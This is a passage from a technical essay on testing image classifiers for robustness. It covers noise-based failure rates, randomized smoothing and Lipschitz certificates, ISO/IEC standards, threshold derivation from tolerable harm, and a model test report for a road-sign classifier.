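Setting r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side ½, so at least half of the noisy images lie within distance r of a failure. The last column of the table compares r with the typical length of the noise for an image with 150,528 values.

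| Failure probability in noise | Half of noisy images lie within | Noise is longer by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 65 |

Making failures a million times rarer, from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, less than doubles this distance.

An assessor can also use the inequality to reject a network. Suppose a network fails on 50 of a million noisy versions of a photograph. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the failure probability is then 0.0039%, so by the inequality at least half of the noisy versions lie within 3.95σ of a failure. With σ = 0.01, that distance is about 0.04, and many attackers could make a change that large.

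The inequality cannot be used to approve a network because it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure. For a given failure rate, that distance is greatest when the boundary is flat. If the failures instead formed thin parallel sheets spaced 0.1σ apart, each a millionth as thick as the gap, a noisy image would land in a sheet about once in a million draws, yet every image would lie within 0.05σ of one. Thinner sheets would make failures even rarer without moving them farther away. Failures in real networks are probably arranged very differently, but a count of failures cannot rule out this arrangement.

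Experiments also support the case. For a flat boundary, −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is also the exact distance from the original image to the nearest failure. Ford and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and for most images the distance to the nearest failure they found was close to this prediction. Networks trained to resist attacks also did better in noise. Several published defences that only hid the network's gradients did not, so a noise test is an easy way to expose a false defence.

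But this relationship has exceptions. An MNIST network trained to resist small changes did resist them, but it got only 78.2% of digits right in strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The flat-boundary formula predicted the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about eight times closer, so an assessor who relied on the poodle rate would have missed this failure.

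Even if the boundary were known to be flat, confirming that the nearest failure is usefully far away could take too many tests. Ford and colleagues calculate that with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the failure probability must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest failure to be more than 5.0 away. Confirming this by plain sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ failure-free tests per photograph, or 9,500 years at 10,000 images per second. Randomized smoothing avoids assuming the boundary is flat by replacing the network's answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the photograph, but this changes the classifier under test.

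### Do the nearby failures matter?

Many systems have no attackers. Nobody gains much from fooling an app that identifies garden birds, for example, so its developers can reasonably care only about failures in ordinary use, and a failure probability of 10⁻³²⁹ under realistic noise is an excellent result. But tests of a network cannot show whether anyone wants to attack it, and attackers may appear after release. If failures are merely uncommon, an attacker also needs no special skill to find one. Someone who keeps submitting new photographs to a network that fails on one in 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding a failure within 1,000 attempts.

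A failure may also be impossible to cause in the physical world. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot control each pixel in a car's camera image, and the sticker must work from many distances and in changing light. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) provides some support for this objection. On a controlled visual task, adversarial errors fell by 90% when the altered images had to be ones the task could naturally produce. The remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images difficult.

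That still leaves a tenth of the errors, and some attackers face no such restriction. A person who uploads an image to an online service controls every pixel. Even a restricted attacker may have enough freedom. Fawzi and colleagues fooled a network with an imperceptible pattern made only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and resized. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial changes kept working from different viewpoints and at different scales. A pass rate provides no evidence about whether an attacker can reach a failure, because that depends on the threat model.

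Shafahi and colleagues raise another possibility, that failures exist but are too hard to compute. This could protect a system in practice. On the spheres, though, 1,000 gradient steps were enough to find errors that 20 million random tests had missed.

One might instead include attacks in the operational profile. Let a be the share of inputs that come from attackers, q the failure rate on those inputs and p the failure rate on the rest. The overall failure rate is

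(1 − a) · p + a · q.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, every attack succeeds, and the failure rate on other inputs, p, is 0.5%. The overall failure rate is then 0.6%, so the network passes a 1% threshold despite having no resistance to attack. Reporting the failure rate on attacks, q, separately solves that problem, but q can still rise when attackers find better methods.

### What ISO/IEC concede

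The standards do not claim that testing can provide a guarantee. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 expresses doubt that test inputs vary enough to provide one, and describes characterising neural network robustness as an open area of research. It adds that validation methods are also limited, because they usually need approximations to handle so many inputs and parameters.

The concession is right, but the reason given is incomplete because it implies that sufficiently varied tests might be enough. Even a trillion different noise patterns would not help for the linear classifier, because random noise almost never points in the one direction that matters. The report does list adversarial examples, and examples that explore the extremes of a domain, among the data issues that can affect robustness.

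TR 24029-1 overstates the benefit of finding such an error in a test. ISO/IEC write that the system can then signal a problem when it encounters "an associated input pattern". This could work if an attacker reused the same image. But the linear classifier fails on everything beyond its boundary, and a list of known failures would cover almost none of that space. For the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples have no characteristic that a detector could look for.

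The draft Part 3 allows a narrower and more defensible claim. It counts a system that passes a targeted test of a property as robust "along that property", so an assessor can report that the road-sign classifier is robust to a stated kind of noise at a stated failure rate. This result would not support a general claim that the classifier is robust within its intended domain, because the draft also counts adversarial robustness as in-domain robustness.

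## Can random sampling ever guarantee robustness to an attacker?

Sampling can support a worst-case claim only if there is a limit on how quickly a network's output can change between the tested points. An assessor can obtain this limit by averaging the network's outputs over random noise added to the input, or by proving a limit for the network itself.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's single answer with a vote. Software adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. If F is the original network, the smoothed classifier is

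G(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(F(x + noise) = c),

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every brightness value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move a photograph before G's label can change. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the noise level σ.
2. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the photograph and note the most common label.
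3. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label. Reusing the first 100 would favour a label that had done well by luck.
4. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound p on the label's probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
5. If p is above ½, report the label and the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise, abstain.

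No change with an ℓ₂ length below R can alter G's label. If the network labels all 100,000 copies of a stop sign "stop", the bound p satisfies p^100,000 = 0.001, which gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of 3.81σ.

| Copies labelled "stop" | Lower bound p | Radius | Radius if σ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ | 0.57 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ | 0.32 |
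| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ | 0.06 |

Running a million copies would raise the largest possible radius only to 4.35σ. More noise also gives a larger radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has a typical length of 194, about 100 times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. Networks trained on clean images do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

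### Why the guarantee holds

When an attacker moves the photograph, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote falls fastest for a network with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. Even then, after a change δ the label keeps a probability of at least

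Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above ½ while ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, for example, an attacker who moves the photograph by 0.5 can lower the probability of "stop" to 63% at worst, and "stop" still wins.

The proof assumes nothing about the original network. Even if the network's failures formed the thin parallel sheets described earlier, only about one noisy copy in a million would fall on them, so they would hardly affect the vote.

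The linear classifier with 150,528 inputs is a useful check because its nearest failure is known to be 0.388 away. With σ = 0.25, about 6% of the copies cross the boundary, and sampling 100,000 copies gives a certified radius of about 0.383, almost the true distance. With σ = 0.01, all the copies agree and the certified radius is only 0.038, which is correct but much too cautious.

### What the certificate covers

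The certificate applies to G, so a car that runs the original network gets no protection from it. To use G, the car must hold a vote on every photograph it takes. Choosing a label needs far fewer copies than certifying one, but Cohen and colleagues still needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph with 100 copies. A car at 90 km/h travels nearly four metres in that time. Their voting procedure also abstains when the result is too close, which happened on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can therefore alter an image until the vote is nearly tied, leaving the car without an answer even though G's label has not changed.

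Each certificate covers one photograph and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that this chance makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more copies. The second point seems too pessimistic. With 100,000 unanimous copies, cutting the chance of error to one in a million lowers the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

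A certified label can also be incorrect. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong about a photograph will mislabel slightly altered versions of it too.

A certificate is also restricted to changes within a given ℓ₂ distance. An attacker who spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image can alter each value by only a third of one brightness step. RobustBench's ImageNet test lets the attacker alter every value by four steps, which is a change of length 6.1. A certificate for 0.5 therefore does not cover that attack, or a sticker or rotated sign that changes the image by more than 0.5.

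### From certificates to a failure rate

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of photographs that get the correct label and a certified radius of at least r. It gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which failed attacks cannot do.

Suppose the road-sign developers build a smoothed classifier and test it on 2,000 independent photographs. It labels 1,960 of them correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The developers count the other 40 as failures, although some may not be vulnerable. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 2.6%, and adding 0.1% for wrong certificates gives 2.7%. The classifier therefore meets a 3% threshold against every attack of length up to 0.5, including attacks not yet invented. This result holds only if the photographs the attacker starts from resemble those in the test.

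Published results on ImageNet are much worse than this, though they have improved a lot. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report some of the best in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They pass each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, before classifying it. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier as a single network. They also train the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. The table gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on unattacked photographs in brackets.

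| Length of the attack | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The newer figures come from only 100 photographs, so the 95% interval for the 74% runs from about 64% to 82%. Smoothing still reduces accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a larger classifier of the same family, which classifies 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly without smoothing. The two classifiers differ, so the gap of about ten points is only a rough estimate of the loss.

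Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. At that rate, 2,000 photographs would take 61 hours. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 10,000 copies instead of 100,000, but each copy must pass through a denoiser with 552 million weights. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that calculating the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network makes certification nearly ten times as fast as the standard method.

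A weaker guarantee can save much more computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the full certificate with a faster check, calibrated on a small set of unlabelled images. In one ImageNet test, with attacks of length up to 0.14, this cut the number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 51. The check approved 56% of images, while full smoothing certified 70%. However, the guarantee holds only on average across images, and the check may approve up to 5% of future images even though an attacker has changed their label. The guarantee also requires the original images to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so an attacker who can choose which photograph to start from may exceed the 5% limit.

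### Sampling with a proved Lipschitz constant

Smoothing works because Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability cannot change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original network. The noise is unnecessary if someone can prove a similar limit for the network itself. This limit is the Lipschitz constant L, which CLEVER only estimates. With a proven L, a tested input's label also holds for every input within a distance of its lead divided by L, so enough tests can cover a whole region.

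This works well when the perturbation has only one parameter. For example, a network must recognise the car image at every angle from −5 to +5 degrees. If the lead changes by at most 20 points per degree and is at least 1 point at every tested angle, each test rules out failures within 0.05 degrees on either side. 100 evenly spaced tests therefore prove that no angle in the range fails. Random angles leave gaps, so the assessor would need about 1,000 of them for a 95% chance of covering the range.

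The method would also expose the narrow failure between 3.10 and 3.11 degrees. At 3.15 degrees, one of the evenly spaced angles, the lead could be at most 0.8 points, so the assessor would know the proof had failed there and could test more closely.

Changes to individual pixels are a different matter. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius. If the attacker can reach any point within distance R and each test clears a ball of radius r, the assessor needs at least

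(R/r)^d

tests to cover the region.

| Values in the input | Minimum tests if r is half of R | Minimum tests if r is 99% of R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 10²³⁶ | 2,600 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 10⁹²⁵ | 26 trillion |
| 150,528 | 10⁴⁵³¹³ | 10⁶⁵⁷ |

Even if each test established robustness out to 99% of the required distance, covering the region around one CIFAR-10 image would take 81 years at 10,000 images per second. Sampling is practical only for perturbations with a few parameters, such as rotation or exposure time. For pixel changes, each test would have to establish robustness over such a large distance that a single test on the original photograph would cover everything the attacker can reach.

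That requires a small L, which ordinary networks do not have. Multiplying the limits of a network's layers gives a provable limit for the whole network, but it is usually far too high. With 20 layers that could each double a change, the product is about a million, so a lead of 7 points would certify a distance of only 0.000007. A large lead alone does not protect a network. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network losing a lead of 10.2 points within a distance of about 0.07.

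Researchers therefore design networks in which no layer can amplify a change. Running such a network once gives a certificate with no sampling error, but these networks are less accurate. Hu and colleagues built one with two billion weights that correctly labels 41.0% of unattacked ImageNet photographs. At an attack length of 1.0, its certified accuracy is 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of this type. The smoothed classifier in the previous table does much better, with 64% certified accuracy and 79% accuracy on unattacked photographs.

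These proofs also depend on the software that calculates them. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one certification program found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST digits at a distance of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. A common method for calculating a layer's limit approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the limit and makes the certified radius too large. Standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no fixed limit.

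### Settling for most perturbations

Probabilistic robustness requires a network to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them, so it makes no claim about the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes training networks to meet this requirement. For each photograph, the probability that a random perturbation causes an error must stay below a chosen tolerance, such as 1%. An assessor can check this by sampling. *PRBench* (2025) is a standardised benchmark for this kind of robustness.

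Probabilistic robustness is easier to achieve than robustness to every perturbation. According to Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a probabilistically robust network can be as accurate as the best possible classifier in high-dimensional settings, while a network that must withstand every perturbation cannot. Training for probabilistic robustness also takes no more examples than ordinary training, while worst-case training can need arbitrarily many.

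Meeting this goal does not support any claim about an attacker. The linear classifier meets any tolerance an assessor might choose, yet the attacker succeeds every time. The goal is still sensible for noise, blur or rotation that occurs by accident.

The same noisy copies can lead to opposite results for the original network and the smoothed classifier. If 10% of the copies get a wrong label, the original network clearly fails a 1% tolerance. The smoothed classifier is still certified up to 1.26σ, because the correct label wins the vote by a wide margin.

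### Where the hybrids would fit in the standards

The ISO/IEC draft Part 3 doesn't mention randomized smoothing or certified radii. It does include the estimated Lipschitz constant and a reliability-engineering method that is the same as probabilistic robustness, though the draft uses a different name for it.

Smoothing does not fit the draft's contrast between sound formal methods and unsound statistical ones. It is not strictly sound, because it can wrongly certify a photograph. However, the user chooses the maximum chance of that error in advance, and multilevel splitting offers no comparable limit.

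Smoothing also doesn't clearly fit any of the three families in TR 24029-1, because its theorem is formal but depends on a number from a statistical test that another laboratory can repeat. Probabilistic robustness is purely statistical. A Lipschitz certificate is a proof, so it belongs with the formal methods in Part 2, even if an assessor uses it at 100 chosen angles.

An assessor could already use smoothing under the draft's rule for targeted tests by counting a photograph as a failure unless the classifier labels it correctly with a large enough certificate. This would be a strict test, since a photograph without such a certificate may still be safe. Hedayatnia and colleagues' classifier would fail this test on 26% of ImageNet photographs at an attack length of 0.5, compared with the 21% it mislabels when nobody attacks it.

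## How should a threshold be set and a result be reported?

The ISO/IEC draft Part 3 requires organisations to justify their thresholds but gives no method for finding them. Developers can derive a threshold by deciding how much harm is tolerable and then working out how robust the network must be to stay within that limit.

### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe this approach for safety-critical computers. An analyst first studies the larger system, estimates how likely each kind of computer failure is to cause an accident, and derives the computer's target from that. For the road-sign classifier, the steps could look like this, with invented figures:

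1. The car maker tolerates one injury crash caused by a misread sign per 100 million km (H = 10⁻⁸ per km).
2. A car passes two signs per km (K = 2).
3. One wrong label in 20 is dangerous, such as a speed limit read too high (d = 0.05).
4. The car compares each label with a digital map, which misses 1% of the dangerous ones (m = 0.01).
5. One in 1,000 of the labels that the map misses leads to a crash, because the driver usually notices or the road is clear (c = 0.001).

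The highest tolerable failure rate is then

p = H / (K · d · m · c) = 10⁻⁸ / (2 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.001) = 1%.

An error in any of these figures makes the threshold wrong too. If the map misses 10% of dangerous labels instead of 1%, the threshold falls to 0.1%. This could easily happen at roadworks, where the map is out of date and the temporary signs look unusual. Littlewood and Strigini report that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The developers should therefore measure how often the map misses an error on signs that the network misread, not on signs in general.

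These measurements also need a lot of data. To show that the map misses at most 1% of dangerous labels, the developers need 299 dangerous labels, all of them caught. A network that fails on 1% of signs produces one dangerous label per 2,000 signs, so collecting 299 takes about 600,000 signs. Showing on the road that only one missed label in 1,000 leads to a crash would take about 300 million km, as much driving as measuring the crash rate directly. Splitting the problem into steps saves effort only if the developers can stage the failures, for example by feeding a car wrong labels in a simulator.

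The threshold and the test must also use the same unit. A camera may photograph a sign 30 times as the car approaches. If the car acts on each image separately, K is 60 and the threshold is 0.03% per image. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) counts each decision by a classifier as one test case, not each sensor reading.

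### Dividing the limit among conditions

The 1% limit applies to the average over all use, so the developers can set a different limit for each condition, as long as the average of those limits, weighted by each condition's share of signs, is at most 1%. The table uses the expected shares of day, dusk and night driving and the classifier's original test results. The upper bounds are one-sided at 95% and treat all photographs as independent.

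| Condition | Share of signs | Equal limits | Unequal limits | Measured failure rate | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 90% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.68% |
| Dusk | 8% | 1% | 2% | 1.0% | 1.45% |
| Night | 2% | 1% | 6% | 2.5% | 3.15% |

With equal limits, the classifier passes only by day. It passes in every condition with unequal limits, but a van that drives only at night could then have six times the tolerable crash rate. Equal limits are fairer if every owner should get the same protection. As with any threshold, the developers have to choose the split before they see the results.

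### How the limit compares with safety targets

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL). For systems that work continuously, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures. The last two columns show how much failure-free testing would be needed to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that a system meets that limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 systems running non-stop |
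| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 342 years |

At 50 km/h, a car passes 100 signs an hour. If the network fails on 1% of them, then once every 2,000 hours it produces a dangerous label that the map does not catch. That rate is 50 times the SIL 1 limit. The 1% threshold is tolerable only because an alert driver or an empty road keeps nearly all of these labels from causing a crash. To meet SIL 1 with the same map, the network could fail on at most 0.02% of signs. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 15,000 independent tests without a failure, which is still practical.

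Civil aviation has a much stricter requirement, which Littlewood and Strigini cite as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They consider it reasonable because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But it is hard to demonstrate. If an observer starts with no prior knowledge and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

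Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to the same conclusion at NASA. If a system may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also give a formula for converting a target P for a mission of length t into a failure rate per input:

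p = −ln(1 − P) / (K · t),

where K is now the number of inputs per unit of time. At ten inputs per second, the flight target becomes 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the results of an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. For one program, the trend would reach the flight target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested much faster. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need only 16 days of testing.

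An image classifier partly fits this exception, since a computer can run thousands of images a second. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when computing is this fast, the doubt shifts to whether the test set-up and the judgement of each answer can be trusted. They also say they did not set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

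### Giving credit for earlier evidence

An assessor can include earlier evidence through a Bayesian prior, but few assessors could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only the probability θ that the true failure rate is no higher than the developers' goal ε, and the lowest failure rate such a system could have.

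Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. If all n tests pass, the confidence that the true failure rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε, is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a good network only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds p, so the two are as hard as possible to tell apart. Suppose the road-sign developers aimed for a rate of 0.1% and want 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

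| Prior probability that the network meets its goal | Failure-free tests needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |
| Ordinary confidence bound, no prior | 299 |

If one test fails and the lowest possible failure rate is 0.01%, the developer with the 90% prior needs 539 tests instead of 83, more than the 473 that the ordinary bound requires. No number of tests can support a claim that the failure rate is below the goal of 0.1%, because the prior doesn't specify how probable such rates are.

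The main objection is that the 90% prior needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper provides a useful check. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 90% prior thus corresponds to eight comparable networks that all met the goal. A developer's first network gets a prior of only 50%, and the calculation then requires more tests than the ordinary bound. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. Salako and Muhammad accept that the evidence may not determine a single correct prior and recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values.

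Saving 216 photographs of road signs hardly justifies a debate over which prior to use. The method is more valuable when tests are expensive. With a strong prior, Zhao, Salako and colleagues reduce the 275 million fatality-free miles mentioned earlier to 69 million.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that different claims have different worst-case priors, so an assessor cannot reuse a calculation that is conservative for one claim to support another. They also warn that small departures from independence between tests can have a large effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may be correlated.

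### Standards for cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. According to Salako and Muhammad (2026), it gives guidance on building convincing safety arguments and adapts two earlier standards to AI: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that prove inadequate even though nothing is broken. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. These ratings resemble the inputs to the road-sign calculation, but they determine how rigorous development must be rather than how often a network may fail. Ullrich and colleagues judged in 2024 that car standards for AI lagged behind general AI standards in reflecting how much a network depends on its data.

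Littlewood and Strigini criticised DO-178B, then the guidance for aviation software. As they paraphrased it in 2011, it required a very low failure probability, stated that nobody could prove it, and relied on another, insufficient method to certify software. Defenders replied that certifying without such proof was correct because the proof was infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini answered that people still need probabilities to argue about which development practices make accidents rarer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues note that neural networks make assessors depend more on operational testing, which strengthens Littlewood and Strigini's case.

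### Should a standard contain the numbers?

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that general standards leave developers to make arbitrary choices. It compares two networks that detect disease in medical images. One finds kidney cancer in tissue samples, and researchers tested its robustness with six kinds of attack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis, and researchers trained it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Although the tasks are similar, the networks face different threats, so one test procedure would not suit both.

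Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for principles and terms, and adding field-specific standards that list the relevant perturbations. They also propose a shared repository of methods that developers could add to, which would keep the advice current. They point out that the European Commission's request for AI standards already calls for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them.

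General standards have to serve every use, but a 1% limit that suits a sign reader with a map behind it might be disastrous for an insulin pump. Separate standards for each field would take more work to write and maintain. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of general requirements, with sector rules only where strictly necessary, yet expects those requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues call that combination hardly feasible. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

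A standard could avoid much of this conflict by prescribing how to calculate the threshold instead of the threshold itself. The formula is the same for a sign reader and an insulin pump, but the inputs differ. Without specifying any failure rate, ISO and IEC could require developers to state the tolerable harm, justify each step in deriving the network's failure-rate limit from it, and compare a confidence bound with that limit. Standards for individual fields would still have to supply the perturbations and perhaps the tolerable harm.

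### A model report

AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), the Spanish guide mentioned earlier, advises developers to document how they measured robustness, how to interpret the measurement and which thresholds apply. A report on the road-sign classifier in daylight could read as follows, with invented figures.

| Item | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Network | Version 5.2, weights rounded to 8 bits, run on the car's own chip |
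| Domain | Permanent road signs in Germany, by day, in dry or wet weather |
| Test distribution | 120 drives chosen at random from the fleet's daytime driving, January to June 2026, with 50 photographs from each |
| Result | 30 wrong labels in 6,000 photographs (0.5%), of which 2 were dangerous |
| Dependence | Correlation of 0.05 within a drive, so the sample is worth about 1,740 independent photographs |
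| Bound | True failure rate at most 0.88%, with one-sided 95% confidence |
| Decision | Limit of 0.8%, set in December 2025: not shown to be met |
| Perturbations | Motion blur on 2,000 sharp photographs, at exposures of 5, 10 and 20 ms: 0.6%, 0.9% and 2.4% wrong (upper bounds 1.1%, 1.5% and 3.3%) |
| Attacks | AutoAttack on 1,000 photographs, changing each brightness value by up to 4/255: 994 wrong; no claim of resistance to attack |
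| Earlier attempts | One, with version 5.1 and other photographs: 0.9% wrong |
| Exclusions | Dusk, night, snow, roadworks and signs with stickers; 14 photographs on whose label two people disagreed |

The developers could have summarized the same test as "99.5% passed", but that would also describe a test in which 199 of 200 photographs passed, where the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.35%. Without the line on dependence, a reader who knew the sample size would calculate an upper bound of 0.68% and wrongly conclude that the test had shown the classifier met its limit. If the measured failure rate stayed at 0.5%, the developers would need about 175 drives instead of 120 to show a rate below 0.8%.

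Recording the type of failure also matters. The threshold calculation assumed that 5% of wrong labels are dangerous. With 2 dangerous labels among 30 wrong ones, the true share could be as high as 20%, which would lower the overall limit from 1% to 0.25%. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that recording only that a failure occurred, and not its type, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

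### Which changes call for new tests?

A report describes one version of a network in one set of conditions, so a change to either can make part of it invalid.

| Change | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Repeat all tests, with new photographs |
| Lower numerical precision, new chip or new software library | Compare the outputs of both versions on the same photographs; repeat the attacks |
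| New camera or lens | Take new photographs and repeat all tests |
| More night driving | Reweight the results for each condition |
| New country | Take new photographs of the local signs |
| New attack method | Repeat only the attacks |
| Different map check | Recalculate the threshold |

Retraining needs the most work because it can change the network's answer to any image. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper likewise argues that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair to ordinary software can do. Developers may still want credit for the old version's record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how much credit developers can claim if the old version drove 69 million miles without a fatality. If the developers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, far more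 than the old version needed, because the old version's assessment also relied on a strong prior.

A network rounded to lower precision is easier to check. If it gives the same label as the original on all 6,000 photographs, it makes the same errors on them, and nobody has to check the correct labels again. With the grouping by drive taken into account, the two versions could still disagree on up to 0.17% of signs, so the failure rate can have risen by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attacks still need to be repeated, because rounding can move the network's decision boundary slightly without changing any of those labels.
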